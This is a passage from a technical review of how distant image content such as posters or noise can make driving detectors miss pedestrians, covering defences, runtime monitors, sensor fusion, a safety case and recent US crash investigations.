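| Detector | Unchanged images | Attack of L2 size 1 | Attack of L2 size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

LipSSD loses 3 points on unchanged images but keeps most of its accuracy under an attack that leaves the ordinary detector almost useless. A second detector design, FCOS, showed a similar gain. The loss on unchanged images was much larger for the more varied photographs of PASCAL VOC, where mAP fell from 78.7 to 56.6. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at normal speed.

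These results are empirical, so a better attack than the several Lébé and colleagues tried might do more damage. They do not offer a certificate, because the Lipschitz bound does not cover the unconstrained box calculation, the matching of boxes or non-maximum suppression. They also left out transformers, since nobody has a settled way to constrain attention like this.

The tests also provide little evidence about the effect of a poster. The attacks could alter the whole image, so the tests do not measure distant influence separately, and the total changes were small. An L2 size of 3 is equivalent to turning three pixels from black to white, whereas turning a whole 300 × 200 poster from black to white has a size of √180,000 ≈ 424. A constant of 1 would allow the output to change by up to 424, so it would not limit the change in scores that lie between 0 and 1.

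A separate Lipschitz constant for distant pixels would be more useful. Suppose the pedestrian has a score of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, so the score can fall by 0.15. To cover every change to the poster, the constant for pixels beyond the margin must be at most 0.15 / 424, or about 0.00035. The constant for nearby pixels could remain much larger, so the detector would still respond to the pedestrian. This would combine a Lipschitz limit with the idea of a receptive field, because influence would have to become very small with distance but would not have to reach zero.

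### Training a detector to rely less on context

In the 2020 paper *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha and colleagues designed patches that made YOLO miss a whole class of objects without overlapping any of them. They found that limiting the detector's use of spatial context during training made it more resistant. Xiang and Mittal call this the only defence of detectors against patches that they knew of before their own. They object that Saha and colleagues tested it only with a patch that was in the corner of the image and not adapted to the defence, and that the method offers no guarantee.

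One way to limit context is to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = detection error + λ Σ (∂score/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>)²

The sum runs over all pixels *i* outside the protected region, and λ sets how strongly training discourages distant influence. But the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so a detector could have a low penalty and still fail when the poster changes completely, as in the earlier attention example.

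Training on pairs of images avoids this weakness. Each pair shows the same pedestrian in different surroundings, and the penalty is the difference between the two scores. The penalty measures the effect of large, realistic changes, but only those in the training data. ContextShift's training with replaced backgrounds is related, though it does not compare the two outputs directly.

Developers can also use *adversarial training*, which trains the detector on images altered by a search for disturbances that mislead it. Lébé and colleagues compared an ordinary SSD and an SLipSSD on PASCAL VOC after such training. The ordinary detector did slightly better on the two attacks used in training, but SLipSSD did better on the four others, by 2 to 15 points. Robustness gained by training can therefore depend on the kind of attack, and limits built into the network seem to transfer better. Similarly,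 a detector trained only against posters on the right-hand side of the road might remain sensitive to a bus on the left.

Training can make a proof easier, but it can't replace one. If training leaves the pedestrian's score well above the threshold and reduces the effect of distant pixels, even loose bounds may be enough for a proof.

### Locality and small or distant road users

A network that receives only a small area of the image may miss people it could have detected from their surroundings. Small, distant and partly hidden road users are most affected, because their own pixels contain the least evidence. Xiang and Mittal found that certified recall rose strongly with object size. With a patch close by, it was about 60% for dogs in PASCAL VOC, which usually fill much of the picture, compared with about 20% for all classes. In KITTI, 45% of the objects are smaller than the patch. The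 pedestrian 40 m ahead would be too, at about 15 × 39 pixels in a frame shrunk to the width they used.

BagNet-33 is an extreme case, though, because each of its features depends on a patch only 33 pixels wide. Kayhan and van Gemert found the highest accuracy on COCO with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side of the object. A network with a reach of 200 or 300 pixels in the full frame could use all the context within that range, and the poster still could not affect its detections. Such a limit would probably still reduce accuracy, since Nakka and Salzmann's plain convolutional network was less accurate than the version with added pooling. But they measured the labelling of pixels, so their result doesn't show how many more pedestrians a driving detector would miss.

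The drawback of limiting context also depends on speed. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 m to stop, and a pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels high. At 130 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it needs about 111 m, and a pedestrian at that distance is 36 pixels high and 14 wide. A strict limit on context is therefore easier to justify for a city shuttle than for a car on the motorway.

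The requirement for the pedestrian scene covers only people whom viewers can recognise from the protected region alone. If a local detector misses one of them, the cause is its design or training, not the missing context. The requirement does not cover the faint figure near a zebra crossing, and wide context is still useful for detecting it.

A car could run both a local detector and a detector with wide context, and keep every box that either one reports. Suppose that of 1,000 pedestrians within 40 m, the local detector finds 850 and the other finds 120 more. A distant poster might hide some or all of the 120, but none of the 850, provided that no later step deletes the local detector's boxes. The car would detect 970 pedestrians in ordinary surroundings and at least 850 in any surroundings. It would also have both detectors' false alarms and need computing power for a second network. The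 supplier could claim to meet the requirement only if the local detector finds every pedestrian the requirement covers.

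## Runtime checks, other sensors and the safety case

Engineers cannot yet prove that a full-size driving detector will keep finding a pedestrian no matter what poster hangs nearby, so they need other protections. They can check the detector's output while the car is driving and add sensors that a printed picture does not affect. They then have to show in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

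### Checks on the detector's output

A moving car has no reference boxes, so a runtime check has to infer a missed pedestrian from indirect signs.

| Check | Interference it would catch | Interference it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | The detector loses a pedestrian it has been tracking | The poster is in view from the start, so there is no track to lose |
| Repeated detection on crops | The detector finds the pedestrian once the poster is outside the crop | No crop contains the pedestrian |
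| Ensemble disagreement | The poster misleads some detectors but not others | The poster misleads all of them |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | The poster is unlike the training images | A familiar poster and a familiar kind of pedestrian appear in a new arrangement |

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a consistency monitor on YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor requires YOLOv4 to detect a pedestrian within 30 m ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames, so a 60-frame window allows six misses. If a poster comes into view and makes the detector lose a pedestrian it had already found, the seventh miss triggers an alarm after about a quarter of a second, well before the limit of 15 misses.

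Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary drives and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult drives, and the monitor flagged 29 of these. In one, low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. But only violations of the rule counted as failures, so this result is little evidence about how well the monitor catches other failures. In the two drives that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. They suggest adding a rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but applying it would require already knowing which figures are real. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% of drives.

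Repeated detection removes the poster from the detector's input. The tracker predicts where the pedestrian should be, and the detector runs again on a crop around that position. At 40 m, the protected region has 72,000 pixels, so checking ten people means processing about a third as many pixels as in a full frame. The software can also look for people the detector has never found by working through the 28 overlapping tiles described earlier. At two tiles per frame, a full pass takes 14 frames, just within the limit. The crops do not help if a bright panel has caused the camera to darken the image, because they come from that same image.

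In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores that an ensemble of five detectors gave to a stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and used the standard deviation as a sign of uncertainty. If five detectors give a pedestrian 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 and 0, the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.30, which is a clear warning. If a poster hides the pedestrian from all five, every score is 0 and so is the standard deviation, just as on an empty road. All five detectors were trained on COCO, so an arrangement absent from COCO is new to each of them. Doan and colleagues report that one noise pattern can disturb up to 16 detectors at once.

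An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far an image, or the features the network computes from it, lies from the training data. Nakka and Salzmann's Mahalanobis method is related. The monitor can react to a strange poster even if the detector has never found the pedestrian, but a score for the whole image may barely change when a poster covers 3% of it. The monitor will also react to harmless posters. If one new poster in 1,000 hides a pedestrian and the monitor flags every new poster, 999 of every 1,000 alarms are unnecessary.

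The checks also differ in how much they help the planner. If the detector finds the pedestrian in a crop, the planner gets a bounding box to brake for, and a lost track gives it a last known position. An out-of-distribution alarm for the whole image gives no location, so the car can only slow down or stop, and doing that at every new poster would endanger the traffic behind it.

### A network that predicts corrupted output

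Bozoukov, Doan and Donyanavard (2025), in *Generating and Predicting Output Perturbations in Image Segmenters*, tried to learn the warning signs from examples. They first extended the butterfly effect search from boxes to segmentation, using YOLOv8, DETR and images from KITTI. They kept the search's three objectives and ran it with two genetic algorithms, AGE-MOEA and NSGA-II, each with 25 patterns at a time. AGE-MOEA found more varied patterns in less time.

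Both algorithms found harmful noise for both networks. In the paper's example street scene, noise in the right half of the image made YOLOv8 lose the leftmost object, and DETR lost more objects than YOLOv8. The researchers call the noise undetectable to the human eye but report no test with viewers. They also give no figure for how often objects disappeared. The search kept a buffer of only one pixel around each object, so noise could lie almost beside it, and the example with noise in only one half of the image is better evidence of distant influence.

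The noise did not affect some images, so the researchers asked whether a network could predict which ones. Running a search on every training image would have taken too long, so they combined the results of both algorithms into a range of noise. They added random noise from this range to about 1,500 KITTI images and ran the segmenter on each to see whether its output was corrupted. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict from the noisy image whether the output would be corrupted, and tested it on roughly 300 images chosen to resemble the training images.

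| Predictor trained for | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 and DETR | 100% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| YOLOv8 only | 90.0% | 100% | 96.9% |
| DETR only | 94.7% | 100% | 96.9% |

Here, recall and precision refer to corrupted images, not objects. The paper reports the combined predictor's accuracy as 100% in the text but 98.4% in the table.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that DETR is more susceptible to noise. A predictor's precision does not show this directly, but the figures imply that the noise corrupted about 28% of the YOLOv8 test images and 56% of the DETR ones, which supports the conclusion if both sets were chosen in the same way. The figures also imply that the YOLOv8 predictor flagged about 4% of the uncorrupted images, which would be more than one false alarm per second at 30 frames per second.

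The predictors did much worse on images unlike their training data. In a different environment with even lighting, accuracy was about 80% and precision 60%. All three predictors did poorly on dark images, and sunlight caused a false alarm in one example. On bright images from other camera angles, precision was 53%, recall 31% and accuracy 51%. These figures imply that the predictor flagged 31% of the corrupted images and about 28% of the others, so an alarm barely indicated whether an image was corrupted.

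Bozoukov and colleagues suggest using the method where conditions hardly change, such as on a train that always runs on the same tracks. A car needs a warning most in untested surroundings, where this predictor is least reliable. The predictor was also trained on noise, not posters, so even its good results do not show that it would recognise a harmful poster on a familiar street.

### When another sensor is independent

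A lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it registers a poster as a flat surface, whatever picture is printed on it. Radar uses radio waves and does not register the picture either. If one of these sensors has its own detector, and the planner brakes for anything that detector reports, a poster that makes the camera network miss a pedestrian cannot remove the pedestrian from that detector's output.

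A second camera gives less protection. If it points the same way and runs the same network, it records the same poster, and the network will probably miss the same person. A thermal camera is better because a printed picture hardly shows up in a thermal image. Running another network on the same images helps only if the two networks respond differently to the surroundings. In November 2025, according to NHTSA, Tesla added detections from a separate neural network to Summon, a feature that moves a parked car by phone app. A separate network may share cameras, training data or design with the first, so it is not necessarily independent.

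A fusion network can undo the separation between sensors. Many systems merge camera and lidar features before they detect anything, and the network learns how much weight to give each. Suppose it weights camera evidence by 0.8 and lidar evidence by 0.2. A pedestrian with evidence of 0.9 from each sensor then scores 0.9. If a poster lowers the camera evidence to 0.05, the score falls to 0.22, below the detection threshold of 0.25, and the system misses the pedestrian even though the lidar evidence has not changed. Simple software that reports only objects confirmed by both sensors has the same weakness.

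Even fully separate channels can fail together. Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, a calibration error can misplace objects from both, and a very reflective road sign can dazzle both at night. If each channel misses a pedestrian for too long in a share *p* of approaches, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, both channels miss the pedestrian in a share of about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

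For *p* = 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Approaches in which both channels miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

When a common cause is behind 10% of the misses, the joint miss rate is about 100 times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence. Better sensors alone would not help much, because halving the independent misses of both channels would only lower the joint rate from 100.8 to 100.2 per million.

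Testing each sensor separately does not reveal β. To show with 95% confidence that both channels fail together in at most one approach in 100,000, a test team needs to record about 300,000 approaches with both sensors and find no joint miss.

If a poster designed to hide the pedestrian from the camera works every time, the joint miss rate is the lidar channel's miss rate, one in 1,000.

### A safety case for the pedestrian scene

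Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building safety cases, requires developers to record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Chen and colleagues explain that developers must resolve each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The aim is to make developers look for reasons to doubt the system's safety as well as evidence for it.

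For the pedestrian scene, the main claim could be that ordinary distant content makes the car fail to brake in time for a clearly visible pedestrian in at most one approach in 10 million. The claim applies to a car with a separate lidar channel, driving at up to 50 km/h within its operational design domain. All numbers are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
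| Distant content makes the camera miss the pedestrian for more than 15 frames in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 independent approaches with varied surroundings and no such miss | Posters that appear after the test may be more harmful | Accepted as residual risk, with field monitoring |
| When this happens, the lidar channel also misses the pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 approaches with no lidar miss | People who are hard for the camera to detect may also be hard for the lidar | Resolved if the lidar passes again with the pedestrians who had the lowest camera scores |
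| The planner brakes for a pedestrian whom only the lidar reports | Track tests with the camera's detections deleted | A later software version may wait for the camera to confirm | Resolved by repeating the test for each version |
| The car stops within 21 m | Brake tests on dry asphalt | Stopping takes much longer on wet asphalt | Claim restricted to 30 km/h on wet roads |

The first two rates multiply to one in 10 million. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

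The braking defeater shows how an objection can change a claim. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*), where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and their example value of 0.25 for wet asphalt, a car at 50 km/h needs about 47 m to stop. It would hit a pedestrian 40 m ahead even if the camera detected the pedestrian in every frame. At 30 km/h the car needs about 19 m, so lowering the speed limit resolves the objection at this level of friction, but not on ice.

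Assurance 2.0 has five kinds of argument step. *Concretion* turns the vague claim that the car is safe around pedestrians into the specific one above. *Decomposition* splits that claim into four, *calculation* multiplies the two rates, and *evidence incorporation* attaches the test results. *Substitution* replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. Here it replaces a claim about real streets with one about edited recordings, which is justified only if the edits resemble real changes. In Assurance 2.0, such a condition is a *side claim* and needs its own evidence.

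In any safety case of this kind, developers can only record the defeaters they think of. To reduce the gaps, Chen and colleagues propose a template that covers requirements, testing and operation after release, each with headings for people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment. Under "environment", a team might list posters, but only if someone already suspects that a poster can affect the detection of a pedestrian. Chen and colleagues also count confirmation bias and the measurement of confidence among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

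The remaining risk is easier to judge for a whole fleet. The 10,000 cars in the earlier example meet six million pedestrians a day. If every encounter required braking, a rate of one in 10 million would allow a failure about every two days. If only one encounter in 1,000 required it, the same rate would allow a failure about every four and a half years. These failure rates are upper limits under the assumptions of the safety case, and the true rate could be far lower. They do not cover designed posters, which need a separate security claim.

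### What field monitoring adds

Cars in use soon meet surroundings that no test included. A fleet of 10,000 cars has as many encounters in one day as 100 test cars have in 100 days. The camera's log does not show a missed pedestrian, but other data can reveal the miss afterwards. For example, if the lidar tracked a person from 60 m and the camera first reported that person at 20 m, the car can save the recording for review.

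Engineers can then replay the recording with several different surroundings outside the protected region. If the detector finds the pedestrian in those versions, the recording is evidence of interference and becomes a new defeater for the first sub-claim. If it still misses the pedestrian, the cause is probably within the protected region or in the quality of the whole image. The replay has to use the detector version that was in the car, because a retrained one may behave differently.

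Monitoring depends on records in which the relevant events can be found. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD), notes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### What official investigations have established

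US investigations of Tesla and Ford cars in 2025 and 2026 have not demonstrated any case of interference as defined here. The closest is the investigation of Tesla's FSD, which covers nine crashes in glare or in obscurants such as airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, but it refers to "concerns" and has not concluded that the cars are defective.

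Glare and dust change the pixels of the road user as well as the surroundings, so these crashes involve reduced visibility. In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requests material related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The answers could show how much camera performance drops in glare, but isolating interference would require comparisons in which the object's pixels stay the same.

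Lighting also features in the complaints about unexpected braking described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The agency counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without establishing a cause. It is therefore conjecture that shadows caused the braking, and needless braking would suggest ghost detections rather than a missed object.

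Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise was active in two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles, which the US accident investigation agency, NTSB, examined in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. It also named distraction in the San Antonio crash, according to Collision Repair Mag. Newsday reports that a witness there said the stopped car had no working tail lights or hazard lights. This might have made the car harder to detect, but it is a witness's account and does not explain what the camera network did.

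A more recent crash shows how easily surroundings can become a suspected cause. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car among cones, flares and emergency lights. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed this or established that the lights affected the cameras. To demonstrate interference, they would need the recorded frames and a replay that removes the flares and lights without changing the patrol car's pixels.
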